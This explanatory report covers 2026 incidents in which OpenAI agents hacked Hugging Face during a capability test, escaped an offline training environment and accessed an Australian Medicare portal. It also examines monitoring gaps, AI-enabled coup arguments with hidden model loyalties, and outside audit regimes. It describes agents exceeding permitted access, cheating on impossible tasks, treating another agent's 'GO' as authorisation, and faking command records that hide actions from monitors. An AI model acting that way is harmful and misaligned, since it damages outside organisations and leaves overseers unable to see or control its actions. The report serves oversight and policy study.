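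OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines, and failed. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had observed no serious breach in that time.

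This is roughly how limited internal use is supposed to work. But the new monitor leaves the final decision to the person who wants the task finished, and the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published this account, its investigators found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives the fullest chronology, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds an explanation of the agents' behaviour.

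The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure what the models could do. It had also meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with safeguards.

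Many of the test's tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

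The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but gained nothing by it. They were trying to get past a check they had read about in a paper on the test, and OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

No person approved any of this, but some agents acted as if somebody had. One paused because it thought it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. A few agents called the attack unethical and refused to join, but OpenAI can hardly rely on such refusals, since 700 others joined.

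People at OpenAI saw parts of what was happening well before the attack:

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage in a form that made its importance clear |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged odd network activity, and responders traced it to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
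| 5 July | After an internal service broke down, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and restricted access; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated and began to stop the tests |
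| 20 July | Credentials that OpenAI found matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, so the alert that finally led to action came six days after it ended. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting in May and the discovery on 20 July. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI agrees that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

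On-call staff could probably have had the test stopped on 27 June, and responders did interrupt the work on 5 July, but neither group understood what it had found. The team that had seen the message board in May and the leaders who dealt with the outage in July each had part of what they needed to understand the problem. This is much like the responsibility gap in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's weapons example. OpenAI repaired the fault it could see, but the agents found another way out within a day of the restart.

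OpenAI already had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many of its most important training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, so it is testing them on a case it already knows. An alert also achieves little if the person who receives it lets the run continue, as happened on 27 June.

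The most useful change may therefore be that responders are now expected to pause the activity after the most severe kind of alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, staff who were unsure let the test run. OpenAI also aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging activity. Even if both limits are met, an hour can pass between the flag and the pause. During the July incident, the agents posted an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour. The company is working on systems that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

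Stopping the research model completely also took several days. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down every job that used any model in its family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running. A company can stop only the agents it knows about, and OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt all tests of a given kind at once.

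### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to study the attack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

OpenAI gave the investigators the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents at work, including the agents' reasoning. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. The original plan was for two days, but when they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI twice invited them back and supplied more. They estimate that they ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the week they studied.

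OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from 7 July onwards. The investigators did not examine the message boards from May or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. By agreement, they also left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI had responded properly. They could not run the main research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for what they needed.

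OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes this. The investigators could confirm much of what the agents did, but they did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for what its staff saw in May and why they let the test continue in June. Those facts are more important than the agents' actions for judging whether people were in control.

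The investigators, like the people they were investigating, had far too much to read. They gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have detected it. About 7% of the agents' records contained small, successful fakes, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes they found were obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

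METR acknowledged its own conflict of interest. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders in. They say this influenced some judgements about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation would include tracing the behaviour to particular training runs and assessing whether the planned remedies would work. That could take weeks or months.

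A separate pilot of embedded evaluation, in which outside researchers work within a company, examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. The researchers estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from the company's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, so the monitors could not see the rest, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported in October. OpenAI wrote in November that it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. The researchers also found other weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed in its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes, and the public got only a broad summary of their work, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

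### The pauses of August and September

In August OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by being rewarded for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the halt to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI moved staff to security work and tested its research systems for weaknesses. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, while the company ran smaller tests to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

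OpenAI decided on this pause itself, without a new accident forcing it to. The pause was partly a late response to what happened in July and partly a precaution against what Astra might be able to do. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays.

The precautions soon failed. On 20 September a model in training got out of what OpenAI calls its "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web where models can practise without touching real sites. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached a chatbot run by another company. OpenAI discovered this itself and paused the training of its most advanced models. By OpenAI's account, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the pause began on the day of the escape.

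OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI described the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

During those 11 days OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research systems. After July it had cut many of the systems' outside connections but kept some for services such as logging and identity checks. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. They found no easy way to reach the internet while staying hidden from the monitors. That is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI still had many weaknesses in September after spending August searching for them.

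OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has agents constantly looking for gaps. On 28 September, with training still paused, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any such run continues. Its stated goal is a safety case like those in aviation, a written argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable. So far, the company sets this standard for itself.

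### Eighty-four days to tell Australia

People affected by an incident need to be told about it, even after someone has noticed it and stopped the agents. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

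OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover the incident, depending on when in August it did so. This was a failure to notice, like the one at Hugging Face a few weeks later. The company then took at least 10 more days, and perhaps as many as 40, to tell the government. It may have needed some of that time to work out what had happened, but it can act faster. In July it contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the link and made its role public the next day. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products, such as smart door locks, to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe incident.

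Late notice makes it harder for the victim to investigate. An organisation that deletes its access records after 90 days would have had six days from the arrival of OpenAI's message to save those from 18 June. One that deletes them after 60 days would already have lost them.

There have been other cases besides Medicare. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. These organisations had to depend on OpenAI to find the incidents, judge which ones mattered and contact them. Anthropic has also disclosed unsanctioned actions by its models on outsiders' systems.

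### Did people keep control?

The pauses can be read as a good sign that OpenAI has not lost control of its models and cares about more than speed. It withdrew the long-horizon model, shut down the one behind the July attack and twice suspended training that it badly wanted to continue. It also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Agents got around many restrictions, but runs ended when people decided to end them.

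The case against this view is that the decisions mostly came too late. The long-horizon model had already published its results, and Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI learned of the access to Medicare weeks after it happened. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

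For the months up to July, the critics have the better argument. OpenAI's staff could still stop an agent, but that power was of little use while they did not know what the agents were doing or did not recognise how serious it was. The clearest example is the decision to resume testing on 7 July. The agents were under human control that day by any formal standard, because people had stopped the work, examined it and deliberately started it again.

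The September incident supports the more hopeful reading. OpenAI noticed the escape itself, paused quickly and used the time to look for other weaknesses, and the known harm was small. If such responses became normal, stopping after a first minor breach would be a reasonable form of control. But one case is too few to show that they will, and the quick response depended on monitors being able to see what the model did. The faked records in July suggest that monitors may not always be able to.

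Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to order or end any of these pauses. According to the company's November account, an internal group of safety leaders may review its decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. Employees who thought a restart was premature could object or leave. Everyone else had to trust a company that was losing time and money during each pause. One training pause lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, which shows that OpenAI will accept a delay of about that length. The pauses are much weaker evidence that it would stop for six months while a competitor carried on.

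## Could automated coding let a few people act without the rest?

Employees who object to what their company is doing can refuse, complain or leave, but this puts pressure on the company only while it needs their work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could end this dependence on other people's work, so that a very small group, or even one person, could seize control of a country. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and planning political strategy, along with robots that could replace soldiers. Today's coding agents are far less capable than that, but they already do work that companies once needed engineers to agree to do.

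### The argument step by step

The argument rests on five premises:

1. Very large undertakings need the cooperation of many people.
2. Those people can refuse, leak or resign, which limits what their leaders can do.
3. AI will become able to do these people's work.
4. Leaders could make the AI obey them, openly or in secret, and keep the most capable systems to themselves.
5. Existing rules and security practices would not reliably stop a leader who used such a workforce to take power.

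History mostly supports the claim about cooperation. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Even a coup by a few soldiers depends on what many other people decide. In 1967, 60 troops were enough to depose the president of Dahomey (now Benin), but a force that small succeeds only if the rest of the army stands aside.

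Refusing an order is a weak check when someone else will carry it out. Davidson and colleagues cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey, but the next official in line carried out the order. The resignations still turned the dismissal into a public scandal, and Nixon left office ten months later. If an AI system had simply carried out the order, there would have been no resignations to cause a scandal.

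The claim that AI could replace all these people is the most speculative. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level system. The range is wide because estimates of how much computing a human brain does differ by a factor of 10,000. Davidson and colleagues also assume that an AI using as much computing as a brain will perform as well as a person, which nobody can yet know.

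### Loyalty and access

Davidson and colleagues describe three risk factors, one of which is AI that openly obeys an institution's leaders. In their example, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers say these would slow the work. The system will then follow legal instructions that a decent engineer would refuse.

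A model could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve everyone while secretly working for one person. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues considered it very hard to plant such a loyalty in a prominent model, because the technical work would involve so many people that someone would notice. Automated AI research would remove that obstacle. A chief executive could tell loyal agents to build the loyalty into the next model, which would build it into its successor, and so on until governments and armies were using models that carried it.

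The third is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Companies already withhold some models and functions from customers. An executive could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring, saying it would save time. Researchers currently need access to these models to do their jobs, but if agents take over the research, the company has less reason to give them access.

### Who has to agree to a change in software

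Much of the cooperation a software system depends on comes from outside the company that writes the code. The table is simplified, since actual arrangements vary a good deal.

| System | Who has to cooperate today | What agents could take over | Who would still have to go along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment network | Its engineers, testers and operators, the banks that connect to it, and regulators | Most of the coding, testing and routine monitoring | Banks that have to change their own systems, and regulators |
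| Government database | Contractors' engineers, database administrators, and security, privacy and legal staff | Coding, moving data and routine checks | Officials with legal power over the data, and departments whose systems use it |
| AI model's training code | Researchers, engineers, reviewers, safety testers and the staff who run the computers | Possibly almost all the writing, reviewing and testing | Whoever controls the computers and the release, perhaps the same few executives |

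A few insiders would find it hard to redesign a payment network, however good their agents were, because thousands of banks could refuse to connect. Insiders at an AI company could change a model's training code much more easily, because nearly everyone whose cooperation they would need works for that company, which is also best placed to replace those people.

### From 43 people to two

Suppose a government agency pays benefits from a large database. A minister's adviser wants the agency to delay payments to members of certain political groups and present the delays as ordinary. The change needs 40 engineers and the approval of the head of engineering, the security officer and the privacy officer.

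If each of these 43 people has a 2% chance of stopping or exposing the plan, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁴³, or 58%. The agency then adopts coding agents, which write, test and review the change, and it merges the three approvals into one. Now the adviser instructs the agents and the head of engineering approves the result. With only these two people involved, the chance falls to 4%, and in practice it would be lower still because both want the plan to work.

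The 58% probably overstates how safe the old arrangement was. Most of the engineers would have seen only a fragment of the change, such as a new setting for payment delays, and would have had no reason to object. The approvers see the whole change and can block it. If each of the three had a one-in-four chance of refusing, the chance that at least one of them would refuse would also be 58%. The agency could therefore do without all 40 engineers and lose little of this protection, if it kept three approvers who understood the change and whom the adviser could not replace.

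Approval requirements are harder to keep than they sound, because approvers often learn about problems from engineers. If agents do the work instead, the approvers may have only a summary that an agent wrote on the adviser's instructions.

| Safeguard | What happens to it with two people and many agents |
|---|---|
| Engineers refuse or leak | It disappears, unless the model refuses |
| Two people must approve | It survives on paper, but both people are part of the plan |
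| Somebody else controls access to the live database | It survives if neither of the two can replace that person |
| Logs of the agents' work | They survive if the two can't delete them and an outsider reads them |
| Automated tests and monitors | They survive if the two can't change them |
| Complaints from people who miss payments, and the courts | They survive, but they come after the harm |

A model's refusal is a poor substitute for an engineer's, because a model can't resign and call a journalist. The adviser can also open a new session and try again, or split the job into tasks that look harmless on their own. A few agents' refusals did not stop the Hugging Face attack.

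### Concentration without a coup

Checks on power at the benefits agency can disappear without anyone plotting to remove them. Agents are cheaper than engineers, so a company may let people go for ordinary business reasons and only later find that two of its managers can change anything they like. This may matter more than any speedup from automated AI research, because it can happen even if progress stays slow. A company run by a few people is also easier for outsiders to take over, because they have to threaten or bribe two managers instead of forty engineers.

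Hadshar makes a similar argument about whole countries. She expects power grabs to combine with two slower processes. First, if governments raise most of their money from AI companies, they no longer depend on taxes from people's work and lose a selfish reason to look after their citizens. Something similar often happens in countries that live on oil. Second, people become less able to understand what is going on as events speed up and they rely on AI advisers that may favour the companies that built them.

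In a podcast episode recorded in December 2025, she told the host, Qureshi, how this might look in the United States. In her scenario, elections continue, but party insiders choose the candidates with help from biased AI systems. Voters pick whoever promises the most generous state payments. They are getting richer and don't much mind, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Strikes achieve nothing because nobody needs the strikers' work.

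This version is harder to disprove than the coup. That is partly a weakness, because rich companies already influence politics and it would be difficult to say when ordinary lobbying had become something new. But this version also doesn't require soldiers, secret plots or superhuman hacking, and its first step, companies needing fewer people to do the same work, has begun in software.

### Where the argument is weakest

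Agents still need human supervision, even when they lead the research, as Claude sometimes does at Anthropic. Plotters would have to supervise their agents too, perhaps more than an honest company would, because a single unplanned action by an agent, like those in the Hugging Face attack, could expose them. The 80,000 Hours profile says that people may also hesitate to seize power with AI that might turn on them. But supervising the work takes fewer people than doing it did, and the plotters can supervise it themselves.

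Physical force and legitimacy are a bigger obstacle. Code can block a benefit payment, but it can't make police officers arrest protesters or persuade judges to accept a new ruler. Davidson and colleagues agree that open and hidden loyalties become dangerous on this scale only once governments and armies depend on AI. The risk is therefore still in the future for a country whose soldiers are people. It arises much sooner for powers that already work mainly through software, such as the power to pay, identify or watch people.

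Wide access to AI also spreads power. Untrained people can now build software with coding agents, as the healthcare operator did, and journalists or opposition parties can use the same tools to examine a government's accounts. This will help a lot if public models stay close to the best ones, but less if one side can afford to run a million copies of the same model and the other can afford only ten.

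Nearly everybody, including most people who are powerful now, would lose from an extreme concentration of power, so one might expect them to prevent it. Hadshar told Qureshi that they might fail because events move too fast, other crises distract them, or the winners buy them off. These fears are reasonable, but societies have limited powerful companies before, and such a widely shared interest is hard to dismiss.

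### Whether one company could pull away

The argument is most alarming if one company gets far ahead of the others. That could happen if AI improves AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without additional staff or computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether this is happening. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the result is greater than one:

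*return to research × research gained per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms*

They set the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to that score. The result therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5).

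To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, the researchers compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching 15% per point would have taken roughly a tenfold gain, and the researchers think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

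At 9%, an improvement still feeds back into research, but the effect fades. A 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to another 0.6%, which leads to another third of a percent, and so on. A shortage of good data or of computing power for experiments could weaken the effect further.

This is decent evidence against a runaway lead today, but much weaker evidence about 2028. The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the figure has been rising. Their calculation also leaves out the money that better models earn, which a company can spend on more chips. They do not model competition between companies, though they warn that small differences in skill could turn into large differences in power.

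Research can also speed up without producing a single winner. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when organisations share their improvements, the whole field can reach self-amplifying progress even if no organisation could do so alone. Ideas spread partly because researchers publish them or change jobs. If a company replaces its researchers with agents, its ideas no longer spread this way, so automation could lengthen its lead even if research doesn't speed up.

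A short lead matters more when progress is faster. At today's pace, the four-month lag of open-weight models is reassuring. But Davidson and colleagues estimate a 40% chance that, once AI research is fully automated, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months. A rival four months behind would then trail by about as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT. The estimate is a judgement about conditions that have never existed, and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues gives some reason to think it is too high.

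### What the remedies would cost

A leader determined to seize power could try to remove any safeguard first. Davidson and colleagues reply that many people would seize power only if it were easy, so safeguards that make it difficult could prevent most attempts. Safeguards that impose little burden also give a leader fewer excuses to remove them.

Developers could train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, get around a company's security or plant hidden loyalties. This might stop the adviser at the benefits agency, if the model detected what he was doing. But the model would also refuse some honest work, because delaying suspicious payments is a normal way to prevent fraud and looking for security flaws is the first step in fixing them. The developer has to enforce the rule in training, although its executives are among the people the rule is meant to restrain. A government that buys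 the model can put the rule in the contract, so that neither side can drop it alone.

Publishing how models should behave lets customers see whom a model is supposed to obey. The drawbacks are small: it reveals a few trade secrets and gives some help to people looking for loopholes. Lawmakers could require publication, and independent testers could check whether models follow the published rules. But a model with a secret loyalty would follow the rules during the test. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams with access to the training data found a model's hidden aim, while a team that could only question the model did not. Publication therefore needs to come with audits, which require companies to show outsiders some of their most valuable material.

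Logging internal AI use works particularly well for software, because work that once took 40 engineers takes agents many sessions, and each session leaves a record. Logging slows people down a little and exposes their work to colleagues. Executives also have a reason to dislike it, because it creates evidence that a court could demand. A security team can enforce logging for ordinary staff, but only a board, an auditor or a regulator could insist on reading the chief executive's sessions. Logs help less when a single answer does the damage, as it might in a weapons system.

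A company can also make sure that nobody has unrestricted access. Davidson and colleagues suggest giving separate teams control over a model's rules, its training data and the training itself, with several people reviewing the code. The company would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. The fingerprint can't show whether the training was done honestly, so the separate teams matter more. The company would have to keep people it could otherwise replace, partly so that they can refuse to go along. Fifteen reviewers at $500,000 each would cost $7.5 million a year, which a large developer can easily afford, though the delays might cost more. The board could enforce the separation, or a government could make it a condition of its contracts.

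Sharing access is the riskiest remedy, because a capability that helps people defend themselves may also help criminals. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing strategic planning capabilities widely and giving hacking tools first to those who secure critical systems. They would keep military AI out of public hands and have several public bodies oversee it. A developer has little reason to share its best models with its critics, so governments would probably have to require such sharing. The 80,000 Hours profile warns that this could backfire, since stronger oversight of companies may make it easier for officials to seize power themselves. Hadshar therefore told Qureshi that legislatures, courts and investigative journalists should have access to the best models too. If only a president's office could inspect and direct the models, it would have the exclusive access that the remedy is supposed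 to prevent.

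## Outside checks on the companies that build the models

Auditing a model, reading a chief executive's logs and comparing a company's conduct with its rules all require an outsider with access to the company's internal information. No outsider had that access when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Several outside checks now exist or will start soon. They differ in who inspects the company, what the inspectors may see, whether the checks cover models that only staff use, and whether anyone can order the company to stop.

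### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. These rules are separate from the Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. The strictest general-purpose rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

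The Commission can begin by asking for documents. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model's API or source code. It can also require the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw it from the EU market.

A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

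These powers are weaker before a model goes on sale. The Act excludes research, testing and development before then, although the duties on systemic risk are meant to cover the whole life of a model that reaches the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so that model may fall outside the rules altogether. A company that has to withdraw a model from sale in Europe could still use it in its own offices in California.

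### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies' internal use of their models, but it relies on what companies report about themselves. It applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework. The framework must also cover internal use and the security of unreleased models, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. These developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

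The public can't read those summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests. Companies may also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, according to another firm, ZwillGen. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but no inspector visits the company. An earlier draft of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

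The law also limits which incidents companies must report. Loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could argue that the attack on Hugging Face qualified under neither rule.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works in much the same way. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new state office will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

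California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a voluntary audit system for AI developers. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", and expressly does not require developers to hire one. If a developer is sued over harm from its AI, a court may consider an audit but need not accept its conclusion. That gives developers some reason to pay for an audit, and perhaps to look for a lenient auditor. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state register of AI auditors.

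When California did act against OpenAI, it used older laws. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company for public nuisance and unfair competition, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

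Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The suit also seeks $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court order could affect the company much more if the state wins.

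### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this misses a lot, because a model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, and because the danger often depends on the company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model. Some models also recognise tests and may behave better in them. Apollo hopes to be an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during the pre-release stage the paper describes.

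On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". Six days later, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others set out what such evaluators would need. Under these conditions, evaluators would control what they publish and disclose the terms of their access. They would not belong to an AI company, do other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on what they find.

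Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six evaluators have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

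Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three levels, and evaluators at the lowest examine a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started at that level with one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also at an early stage. Accenture has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic, so it would probably fail the Forum's test of independence.

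OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are more limited:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader study of the company's monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope.
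- Transluce, a research laboratory, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

These details come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi, who welcomes the projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo's terms give OpenAI some control over what Apollo publishes. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

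Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. No evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who could read the engineers' messages might have seen in May why the agents' message board mattered. OpenAI responds that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

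Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises are mostly ones the evaluators published themselves. Those terms do fall short of what Altman promised, but the assessments are still worth having, since an earlier pilot of this kind found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring that the public would not otherwise have heard about.

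Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for the regulator. The bank did not choose her and can't end her visit, and if she finds something alarming, the regulator can order the bank to change.

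### The White House Accord and the safety case

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company sets up controls over its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that these work. An outside auditor then tests both. An independent committee of the board reads the audit reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they describe.

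The Accord has no means of enforcement, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Washington is considering whether to give it legal force, according to the page description of Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates only in December. They are to hire the auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the same January date. An auditor hired on time could therefore wait a month for the standards it needs to judge the company.

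Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells such audits, but the question is fair because each company chooses its own auditor.

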